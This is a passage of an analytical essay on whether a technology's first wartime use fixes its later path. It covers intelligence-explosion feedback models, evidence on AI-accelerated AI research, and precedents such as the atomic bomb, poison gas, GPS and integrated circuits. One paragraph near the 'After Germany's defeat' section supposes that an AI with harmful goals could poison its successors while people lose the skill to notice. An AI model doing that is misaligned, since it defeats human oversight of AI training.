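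McCoy's defenders can answer that British officers also had colonial experience, often from India. That makes Britain a poor test of what a country does without an empire. But it also weakens the claim that one war in the Philippines mattered so much, since similar methods were available from several places.

The army cut back its domestic spying in the 1920s, and in 1924 Attorney General Harlan Stone told the Justice Department's investigators to stop watching people for their opinions. President Franklin Roosevelt gave them political work again in the 1930s because he feared fascists and communists. Those decisions affected the eventual size of domestic surveillance more than anything that happened in Manila. Van Deman, meanwhile, had retired to San Diego in 1929 and begun keeping his own files. With volunteers and informers, he collected information on roughly a quarter of a million people,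 which military intelligence and the FBI used until his death in 1952.

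## Amplification first: when a technology speeds up its own development

I. J. Good, who published many of Turing's wartime methods, also wrote the classic argument for runaway development. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

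It follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the second designs one that is 5 percent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

Computer chips have gone through a mild version of this loop for decades, because engineers use computers to design the next chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that AI may be able to take over more of the work. An AI system might replace engineers rather than just help them as a faster chip does, and then each improvement would speed up most of the process.

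### The feedback equation

A simple equation shows what has to be true for progress to run away:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*<sup>β</sup>

Here *A* is how good the technology is and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. The constant *c* covers everything else that affects that speed, such as the supply of chips. The exponent β measures how strongly the technology's current quality affects how fast it improves.

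If β is 0, better technology doesn't speed up further development, and *A* rises by the same amount every month. If β is between 0 and 1, each advance speeds up the next, but *A*'s percentage growth still slows. If β is 1, *A* grows by a constant percentage, like money at compound interest.

When β is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If β is 2 and *c* is 1, the solution is *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*), where the starting level of *A* determines the date *T*. If *T* is 24 months, *A* doubles in the first 12 months, again in the next 6, and again in the 3 after that. In the equation, *A* becomes infinite at month 24. In reality something would run out first, so the equation is only a guide to the period before that.

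Suppose two countries develop AI this way, with *T* at 24 months for the leader and 30 for the follower. The leader starts at 1/24 and the follower at 1/30, so the leader's AI is 1.25 times as good. At month 18 the levels are 1/6 and 1/12, a ratio of 2. At month 23 they are 1 and 1/7, a ratio of 7. The table compares this with weaker feedback that starts from the same ratio, with the follower improving by about 3.3 percent a month at first.

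| Strength of feedback | Leader's advantage at the start | At month 18 | At month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1.25 times | 1.19 times | 1.18 times |
| β = 1 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| β = 2 | 1.25 times | 2 times | 7 times |

A small lead therefore fades when β is below 1 and grows when β is above 1. But the follower in the last row is always six months behind, reaching at month 29 the level the leader reached at month 23. Strong feedback turns the same six-month delay into a larger lead but doesn't lengthen the delay, so the leader gains a lasting advantage only by using those months to stop the follower.

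The follower can also win by having more resources. If extra computing power raises its *c* to 1.3, its progress becomes explosive after about 23 months, slightly before the leader's.

### Two forecasts, and what they would need to show

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for runaway development in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would match people at most tasks by 2027. He thought a lead of months could then be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he expected it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a ban on spreading the technology.

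*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes how this might happen. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the scenario, companies automate their own research and go from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, in about a year. They do this with better software on existing chips, so they don't have to wait for new factories. By the end, data centers are full of superintelligent systems, but the rest of the world hasn't changed.

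Both are forecasts, and both mainly concern rivalry between the United States and China rather than what an army does with AI in a war. They support the first-use claim only if four premises hold: a war makes a state direct AI at AI research, the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating, the leader keeps its lead long enough to use it, and the choices people make under pressure persist. Even if each premise were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only about one in four.

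### Whether a war would point AI at AI research

A government that believed AI could greatly speed up its own development would have an obvious motive to pursue it. Chan and colleagues write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberattacks.

But governments at war tend to prefer quick results, as OSRD did when it put off advanced rockets. That preference would discourage AI research, since a chip running experiments for the next model can't also analyze drone video. A state would probably choose the experiments only if it expected a long war or very fast results from them.

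Companies have also started using AI to speed up AI development without a war to push them. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its own software as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

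Companies are automating AI research mostly for commercial reasons, since it gives them an edge over other AI companies. This is the first major use of AI to speed up its own development, and it is already under way without wartime orders having started it. If it leads to runaway development, that will be poor evidence that the first wartime use of AI determines its long-run shape, even if armies are using AI in combat at the time. A war could still change who controls the process by giving governments a reason to take it over or to decide which companies get chips.

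### How strong the feedback is

The best evidence on the second premise comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

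*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

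The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

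A β above 1 would produce a doubled pace, but a single increase could also come from a new tool that makes every researcher more productive once. In that case, *c* rises and progress settles at a new steady rate. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That looks more like a one-time gain. The pace would have to rise again as the models improve before anyone could be confident that the gains are compounding.

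Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger effect on each researcher. Progress comes from bigger training runs and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and only algorithmic progress speeds up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

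Better algorithms require both researchers' work and chips for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output is the square root of their product. If the number of chips doesn't change, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double or triple output. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that they must work about ten times as fast.

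Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which Cotra takes as some confirmation. People are bad at judging their own speed-up, so the confirmation is limited. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

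### Choosing the next experiment

Writing code faster helps only so much if people still have to decide what to try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from coding. They gave 20 models eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding system did every model's programming. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems, at least two on each, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

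The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing power (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about one-thirtieth as much per run as an expert. Since December 2025, this kind of efficiency has doubled roughly every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

If AI picks better experiments, a laboratory gets more out of the same chips, so this result weakens the argument that a chip shortage will hold research back. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no similar jump in the final scores, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The recent gain was that good answers took less computing power to reach, not that the answers improved faster.

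Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77 percent. Anthropic also says its models still have large gaps in choosing goals. It argues that progress would still compound, because most advances come from trying many small changes, which AI already does well.

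### Can better software make up for a fixed number of chips?

Economists describe the feedback after full automation with *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so each doubling comes sooner than the last when *r* is above 1. The threshold for β is also 1, although β measures something different.

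Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about 18 months of full automation. They caution that the data are limited, and they say that AI's effect on research productivity has not yet reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion, though it is probably getting close.

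The usual objection is that new ideas have to be tested, and testing them requires chips. Suppose that thinking and running experiments each take half of a project's time. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the project finishes a little less than twice as fast. In Cotra's square-root model, making researchers 100 times faster speeds up the work tenfold. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how easily thinking can substitute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats easy substitution between the two as necessary for an explosion.

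Nobody has good enough data to say which model is right. Chan and colleagues conclude that better software alone probably can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it might if small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Alexander replies on behalf of *AI 2027* that many small gains add up even with a fixed supply of chips. In a survey of AI researchers conducted for the scenario, most said that AI help would make their work somewhat faster, which supports him only modestly.

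*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides the feedback differently, into AI doing a larger share of research tasks and AI doing more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it already handles. The second kind of improvement had lower returns in 80 percent of the paper's simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck. The rising share of code that AI writes reflects the first kind, which makes it a rather poor guide to whether progress will keep accelerating.

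In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two forecasters who draw different conclusions from such evidence. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, software alone will produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He doubts the loop would continue that long, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

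METR's results should move people toward Kokotajlo's view, since many researchers had expected much less acceleration by now. Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Erdil mainly questions how long the feedback lasts, and one year of faster progress can't settle that.

### What happened in the bomber plants

Amplification also includes speeding up production, as in American aircraft plants during the Second World War. The engineer Theodore Wright had reported in 1936 that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time a factory's total output doubled. Workers built planes faster as they gained experience, and building faster gave them more experience.

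That is a feedback loop, and it fits the equation. If *Q* is the number of planes built so far, Wright's rule makes productivity *A* proportional to *Q*<sup>0.32</sup>. With a fixed workforce, monthly output is proportional to *A*. Together, these make the improvement rate proportional to *A*<sup>2 − 1/0.32</sup>, so β is about −1.1. Such a plant improves quickly at first, then more and more slowly. After four years, its productivity is only about 1.9 times what it was after one.

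Pressure to meet demand also raised productivity. The economist Ethan Ilzetzki studied the wartime records of individual aircraft plants, using changes in military strategy that shifted demand from one type of aircraft to another. He found that new orders raised productivity more at plants that were already short of capacity. Managers there improved production methods, bought more parts from outside, and worked harder to reduce absenteeism. Ilzetzki called this "learning by necessity". His finding supports the idea that war can speed up a technology's development, but the speed-up depended on the orders.

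The most famous plant was Willow Run in Michigan, which Ford built at the government's request. Three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. Alexander uses it to show how fast industry can change with nearly unlimited money and political support. *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligent AI could manage a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander himself doubts this.

The growth ended when the orders stopped. American factories made about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944 and fewer than 2,000 in 1946, and a car company moved into Willow Run. Bomber production is only a partial analogue for AI research, because a better bomber doesn't help anyone design a better factory. But it shows that money and learning can produce a large wartime increase in output without runaway feedback.

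### How long a lead holds

The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos. Software is easier to steal than a plutonium plant, so a leader in AI might have even less time unless it could move much faster.

A leader would also have to turn better AI into power over its rivals. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that it could do so quickly. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a brilliant plan that would have failed if the Allies had noticed it sooner. An AI could have identified the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky.

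Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side counters the other's drones with jammers and nets, and armies must constantly replace what they lose. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a disarming strike that misses even one missile could lead to intolerable damage. Weisiger adds that a shortage of military power did not cause the American failures in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Weisiger considers hacking the most plausible way for advanced AI to far outperform people, and that exception has become more important since he wrote. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity software flaws in the first weeks of a 2026 security program. Disabling a country takes more than finding flaws, and Weisiger points out that some critical systems have no network connection. Still, his argument is stronger against the likelihood of an easy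 battlefield victory than against that of a large, temporary advantage in cyberattacks.

Rivals might not wait to see who was right. If the United States were three months from superintelligence and China six, Alexander thinks China might consider striking American data centers. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains this as a commitment problem. Both countries would be better off with a deal, but the follower has no reason to trust a promise that the leader could break without consequences. In that case the lead would cause the war, which is the reverse of what the first-use claim requires.

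### After Germany's defeat

The Manhattan Project is a useful test of whether choices made under pressure outlast the reason for them. Its scientists feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators following the armies through Europe had learned that Germany was far from building one. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945. The project tested its first bomb ten weeks later, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

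The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, apparently the only scientist to quit over the change. He later recalled that his colleagues' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others wanted to put off the question until the war with Japan was over, and some were worried about their careers.

Momentum is only part of the explanation, because the United States was still at war and its officials had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943. The period after Japan's surrender is more revealing. Many scientists returned to their universities, and the country had only nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. The work became urgent again only when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The laboratories and plants had stayed open after their original purpose was gone, so the government could then build up quickly, and it had about 50 bombs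 by 1948.

Similarly, a government might build a wartime program for automating AI research because of one enemy and keep it because of another. Alexander expects that if progress were very fast, there would be no time for legislation or a public campaign, and safety would depend on a few company insiders. Those insiders would then decide whether to put an unsafe system to work early.

AI could also pass on mistakes in a way that bombs could not. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI systems help to train their successors, a system with harmful goals could "poison" the next one. People who had handed over most of the research might no longer have the skills to notice. But developers replace their models every few months, so they have many chances to correct an ordinary error. Mistakes would most plausibly persist if people lost control of the process, and then it would hardly matter whether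 war or commercial competition had caused the hurry.

### War as a brake

A war could slow AI research, although the argument so far has assumed the opposite. Anthropic lists a sudden fall in the supply of chips or electricity among the things that could dramatically slow AI progress, and a large war might cause both.

Taiwan is the main concern because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a 2026 forum discussion, suggests that a war there could delay AI if the United States lost its supply of Taiwanese chips, trade between the United States and China stopped, or each side damaged the other's power grid. This is speculation, and nobody has measured how much such a war would slow AI research. But the supply of chips clearly matters, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

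In the feedback equation, the war would lower *c*. In the earlier example with β at 2, if a war halves the leader's *c* at month 12 while the follower's stays the same, the leader reaches explosive growth at month 36 instead of month 24, and the follower gets there first, at month 30. When feedback is strong, a loss of chips can change which country leads as easily as extra research money can.

One contributor to the forum discussion thinks the loss of Taiwan's chips could leave the United States and China with about equal computing power. Progress would probably be slower, but the race would be closer. Neither side would have a lead it could give up to spend time on safety.

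The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have not destroyed the factories that make advanced AI chips, so they are weak evidence about how much such damage would slow AI research. Whether a war speeds up or slows down AI research probably depends more on whether the fighting reaches chip factories, power stations and shipping routes than on how armies use AI.

Even a severe slowdown might not last. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* concludes that a nuclear war would shrink the world economy greatly, but that most technological knowledge would probably survive. The surviving powers would be more frightened and hostile, so they would have stronger reasons to rush toward powerful AI and would probably be less careful.

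## What keeps or overturns a wartime path once the war ends

After a war, governments can make rules about the weapons developed during it, legislators can change who owns the technology, and civilian customers can outspend the armed forces. Any of these can overturn a wartime arrangement or make it permanent.

### Poison gas and bombing

Armies first used poison gas and aerial bombing on a large scale in the First World War, so the two are a good test of whether first use settles the rules.

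Governments had tried to restrict both gas and aerial bombing before the First World War. At The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas, and not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the balloon ban in 1907, but Germany and France, among others, did not join. When German troops attacked with chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, they released it from cylinders, which let their government argue that it had fired no projectiles. The other main armies soon used gas too. Gas injured about a million soldiers and killed perhaps 90,000, while German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain.

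The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war. Governments could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, but the main armies in Europe hardly used their large stocks on the battlefield in the Second World War. A 1993 treaty also banned production and possession.

Bombing remained in use after the First World War. Lawyers drafted rules in 1923 against bombing meant to terrorize civilians, but governments never adopted them. By 1945 air raids had killed hundreds of thousands of people in German and Japanese cities. A 1977 treaty prohibits treating a whole city as a single target, but air forces still bomb routinely.

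The same war therefore led to opposite rules for two new weapons, so the strong form of the first-use claim fails for rules as it did for designs. Its defenders could reply that the horror of gas in the trenches produced the ban. But if first use can lead to either acceptance or revulsion, the claim can't be used to predict anything unless its defenders say in advance which to expect.

Military usefulness explains much of the difference between gas and bombing. By 1918 soldiers had gas masks, the wind could blow gas back on the side that released it, and an enemy could retaliate with gas. Bombers seemed able to win wars, and no major power was going to give up aircraft. But usefulness doesn't explain everything. Germany had tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not know about, and did not use it, partly because its leaders wrongly assumed that the Allies had something similar.

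### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Japan in August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls the usual explanation, deterrence through fear of retaliation, "either wrong or incomplete" (Tannenwald, 1999, *The Nuclear Taboo*).

Deterrence works best against an enemy that can strike back, but the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's later book compares the decision to bomb Japan with the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, where American leaders considered using nuclear weapons but did not. She argues that a taboo had developed, and leaders had come to see nuclear use as wrong, not merely risky.

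Some of the best evidence that leaders felt constrained by the taboo on using nuclear weapons comes from those who wanted to be rid of it. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo.

There are other explanations. Deterrence was present in that war, since the Soviet Union backed North Korea and had the bomb by then. Tannenwald also acknowledges that theorists who stress self-interest can explain a taboo. Nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and there is no good defense against them, so a convention against using them is in everyone's interest, perhaps especially that of the strongest nuclear powers.

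Surveys have cast doubt on how strongly the public holds the taboo. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that close to 60 percent of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls this kind of research impressive but contested, and objects to sorting every motive into either rational calculation or moral norms. Presidents, not survey respondents, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so Tannenwald's case studies are probably the better evidence. Both explanations weaken the first-use claim, because the rule that emerged is the opposite of what the United States did in 1945. That reversal did not extend to possession, and nine countries now have about 12,000 warheads between them.

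### Rules that nobody negotiated

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argues that armed forces can also set standards through what they routinely do, before diplomats have agreed on anything. It distinguishes fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right and are debated publicly by governments, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organization. A procedure that enough armed forces find efficient can come to seem morally right as well.

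*Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) uses air defense as its main example. A crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so engineers automated detection and tracking. The American Aegis system, which protects warships, has four modes. In one, a person controls whether to fire. Another is designed for when the crew is incapacitated, and lets the system fire by itself.

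During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The army kept the Patriot in service, and other countries continued to buy it. Bode and Huelss call the general process "silent norm-making". Having a few seconds to object to a machine's choice comes to count as human control, and governments then have a reason to resist any treaty banning equipment they already own.

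One precedent involves a 1936 agreement that required submarine crews to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War as a practice that undermined such norms. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on this, because the British and Americans had done much the same.

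But routine use of a weapon does not always prevent a ban. Governments banned gas even though its use was routine by 1918. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had made them a standard weapon. Bode and Huelss note that comprehensive rules on chemical weapons came only after the weapons had been used. A partial ban had existed since 1899, however, so critics could accuse Germany of breaking its word from the first attack. Practice probably matters most when many armed forces depend on a system, as they do on air defense, and no earlier rule restricts it.

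Crews got used to automated air defense over decades of patrols, tests and exercises, mostly in peacetime. If Bode and Huelss are right, a weapon's first use in war may matter less than the years of training with it.

### Who owned the atom

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission but kept the technology within the government. The commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. Anyone who already owned these materials had to give up title to them and received compensation. Researchers could get the materials from the commission, but never enough for a weapon.

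The armed forces kept some influence. An officer could head the commission's weapons division, and representatives of the War and Navy Departments could take objections to their secretaries, who could bring them to the president. Congress wrote in the act's first section that the law would need revision because nobody could yet tell what civilian atomic energy would do to society.

In 1954, Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The new law let companies own reactors and use the government's nuclear fuel, and it made patents easier to get, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

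A second entry, *Atomic Energy Acts*, explains why opinion changed. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, so extreme secrecy no longer protected an American monopoly, and the United States needed allies. Republicans on the responsible committee had always favored private ownership and had been drafting amendments since 1950, and Eisenhower's election gave them a president who agreed.

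Foreign competition and a change of government ended the wartime monopoly on reactors fairly quickly. The secrecy rules for weapons lasted much longer. Power companies had pressed for reactors, but no comparable industry wanted to publish bomb designs. Congress decided in 1946 that information on how to make nuclear weapons would be secret from the moment anyone produced it, without an official having to classify it, and that is still the law.

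### The blurred signal

In 1973 the Pentagon began developing the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver calculate its position from timed satellite signals. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to let civilians use the system once it was ready. Armies first relied heavily on GPS in the Gulf War of 1991, eight years after that promise.

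To keep enemies from getting the full benefit of GPS, the Pentagon degraded the public signal from March 25, 1990. The government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points* give the resulting error as about 100 meters. In September 1990, as American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia, the Pentagon reduced the degradation to zero, and it did not restore the usual level until July 1991. The armed forces were short of military receivers, and many soldiers carried civilian ones, so the degraded signal would have misled American troops. In this case, wartime use made a military system more open for ten months.

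In 1996 President Clinton announced that he intended to stop degrading civilian GPS signals within ten years, and he did so on May 1, 2000. Clinton (2000) said in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. According to a government fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), GPS had more than 4 million users, and its market was expected to grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years.

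Civilian demand was one of several reasons the government stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. The secretary of defense had recommended the change, according to the White House, and the armed forces had shown they could deny the signal to an enemy in one region without affecting the rest of the world. Degrading the signal also gave less and less protection, because the Coast Guard and others were broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error. The official page on *Selective Availability* explains that the government made the change permanent in 2007, when it decided to buy its next satellites without the feature.

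Clinton changed the rule for using GPS, but the US military still controls the satellites. Governments that did not want to depend on GPS had to build their own systems, as the European Union did with Galileo and China did with BeiDou.

### How civilians took over the chip

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild soon found a way to manufacture them. Neither worked on a military contract. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) recounts that the armed forces were then paying for other ways to shrink electronics, and that the Army alone spent $26 million on one that was not widely adopted.

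Private customers were skeptical of integrated circuits at first. IBM, the largest, decided not to use them in its new line of computers. Two government projects moved the circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and shortly afterward the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

| Year | US government's share of sales | Sales to the government (millions) | Sales to everyone else (millions) |
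|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | $4 | $0 |
| 1963 | 94% | $15 | $1 |
| 1964 | 85% | $35 | $6 |
| 1965 | 72% | $57 | $22 |
| 1966 | 53% | $78 | $70 |
| 1967 | 43% | $98 | $130 |
| 1968 | 37% | $115 | $197 |

The table uses Slomovic's figures, and the government's purchases for the first three years are estimates. The government totals include NASA and a few other civilian agencies, so the purely military share was lower. The government never cut back during this period. It bought more than three times as much in 1968 as in 1964, but sales to everyone else rose from $6 million to $197 million.

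Large early orders helped manufacturers learn to make integrated circuits cheaply. Electronics World (1965) reported that many had once cost more than $100, while some basic types for industry by then cost a dollar. The prospect of military sales also drew in private money. Noyce wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million from the government had grown into about $100 million of research spending.

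In Slomovic's table, the government's share for all semiconductors peaked at 48 percent in 1960 and had fallen to 12 percent by 1977. Ruttan's figure for 1960 is almost 80 percent. Slomovic's figures are probably more reliable because they draw on yearly Commerce Department counts, and they suggest that the military's early hold on the industry was weaker than Ruttan's figure implies.

By the late 1970s the armed forces were struggling to get the chips they wanted. They needed parts that could survive heat and radiation and that would stay in production for as long as a weapon was in service. They also ordered in unpredictable quantities, and commercial manufacturers had better customers. In 1979 the Pentagon started a program to develop fast military chips. It was expected to cost about $200 million, but the cost was approaching $1 billion by 1988. Intel refused to take part, partly because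 security rules might have kept it from selling the results.

Companies had worried about such rules from the start. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor with its own money and told the military only a week before the public announcement, because it feared that officials would classify it. If the work had been done under a military contract, the transistor might have been kept secret, as Colossus was.

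### Does competition decide in the end?

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued that military and economic competition selects technologies over time, whatever people used first. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he repeated the old comparison of technology to an open door and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

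A community can choose almost any technology for a while, but if a rival adopts something that makes it richer or stronger, the community must eventually copy the rival or lose resources to it. Conquest can be rare, because people who fear losing will change in advance.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms for more than two centuries. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had industrialized and rearmed. He overstates the restrictions, since Japanese lords kept arsenals and farmers used guns against animals. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons while the sea protected it, and it changed course once steamships removed that protection.

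In another of Dafoe's examples, British electricity, a war helped end a path that had begun in peacetime. Towns ran their own small power stations, which suited a tradition of local government, until the cost became too high. In the interview, Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926, after shortages in the First World War had exposed the weakness of the local systems.

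How quickly competition replaces a wartime design depends on how much better the alternative is. If 90 percent of an industry uses the wartime design and 10 percent uses a better one, and the better design's users grow 5 percent a year faster than the others, they will make up half the industry after about 45 years. This would take about 12 years with a 20 percent advantage and about 220 with a 1 percent advantage. Increasing returns of the kind Arthur described would slow the shift or stop it.

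The first-use claim implies that a wartime feature will last even if it puts its users at a disadvantage, and that countries with different wartime experiences will stay different. Dafoe's theory implies that such features disappear as competition increases, that countries under the same pressure become more alike, and that unusual choices last longest where people face the least competition. Both theories predict that a wartime design will last if it is also the most competitive one, so such a case doesn't help decide between them.

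Integrated circuits fit Dafoe's theory well. Civilians wanted them for their price, weight and reliability, and the government's early purchases gave it no lasting control over the industry. The 1954 change in atomic law and the end of GPS degradation also fit, because foreign rivals and civilian users had increased the disadvantages of the old restrictions. Britain and France's decision to drop their own reactor designs for American ones fits too.

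The nuclear taboo is harder to explain this way. The United States lost the Vietnam War without using its most powerful weapon, and no more ruthless power took its place as a result. A defender of Dafoe could answer that nuclear weapons would not have won the war, or would have driven away American allies. That may be right, but the theory needs a measure of usefulness that does not depend on the outcome, because if whatever survives counts as useful, the theory can never be wrong. Nobody has a good measure of this kind for the taboo, though engineers can supply one for a computer chip.

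Dafoe thinks many claims of path dependence are probably overstated, but he accepts that a city built around cars is hard to rebuild for pedestrians. He also thinks military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, which should leave more room for early choices to last. The blogger criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, cites premodern societies that took surprisingly different technological paths as evidence against strong determinism, though some of those societies may have faced few serious rivals.

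Timescale accounts for much of the disagreement. Dafoe observes that scholars tend to see choices when they study events up close and patterns when they study centuries. The first-use claim is about decades, and over that period competition can make its strong form false while its weak form still mostly holds.

### When a wartime path survived

Military choices seem to have lasted best when civilians wanted the same thing for their own reasons. The armed forces favored silicon transistors because germanium, the main alternative, worked over a narrower range of temperatures. Chip makers then stayed with silicon largely because it forms a good insulating oxide layer, which integrated circuits need. Most of these cases are American, though, and several concern preparations for a war that never came.

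Even if civilians have no reason of their own to keep a military choice, it can last when the alternatives are only slightly better or worse. Competition then puts little pressure on the choice, and a head start can determine which option prevails, as it may have for light-water reactors in the United States. Choices about control last when one organization owns something that others cannot easily copy. A government can keep control of satellites for decades, but it could not do so with public-key cryptography once university researchers had discovered the idea independently.

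Whether a rule holds seems to depend more on who would have to give something up. Air forces considered bombers essential, while most generals could do without gas. Weapons secrecy has lasted since 1946, partly because few people outside government lose money by it. The degraded GPS signal lasted only ten years. It inconvenienced millions of people, who could increasingly get around it.

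## AI in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

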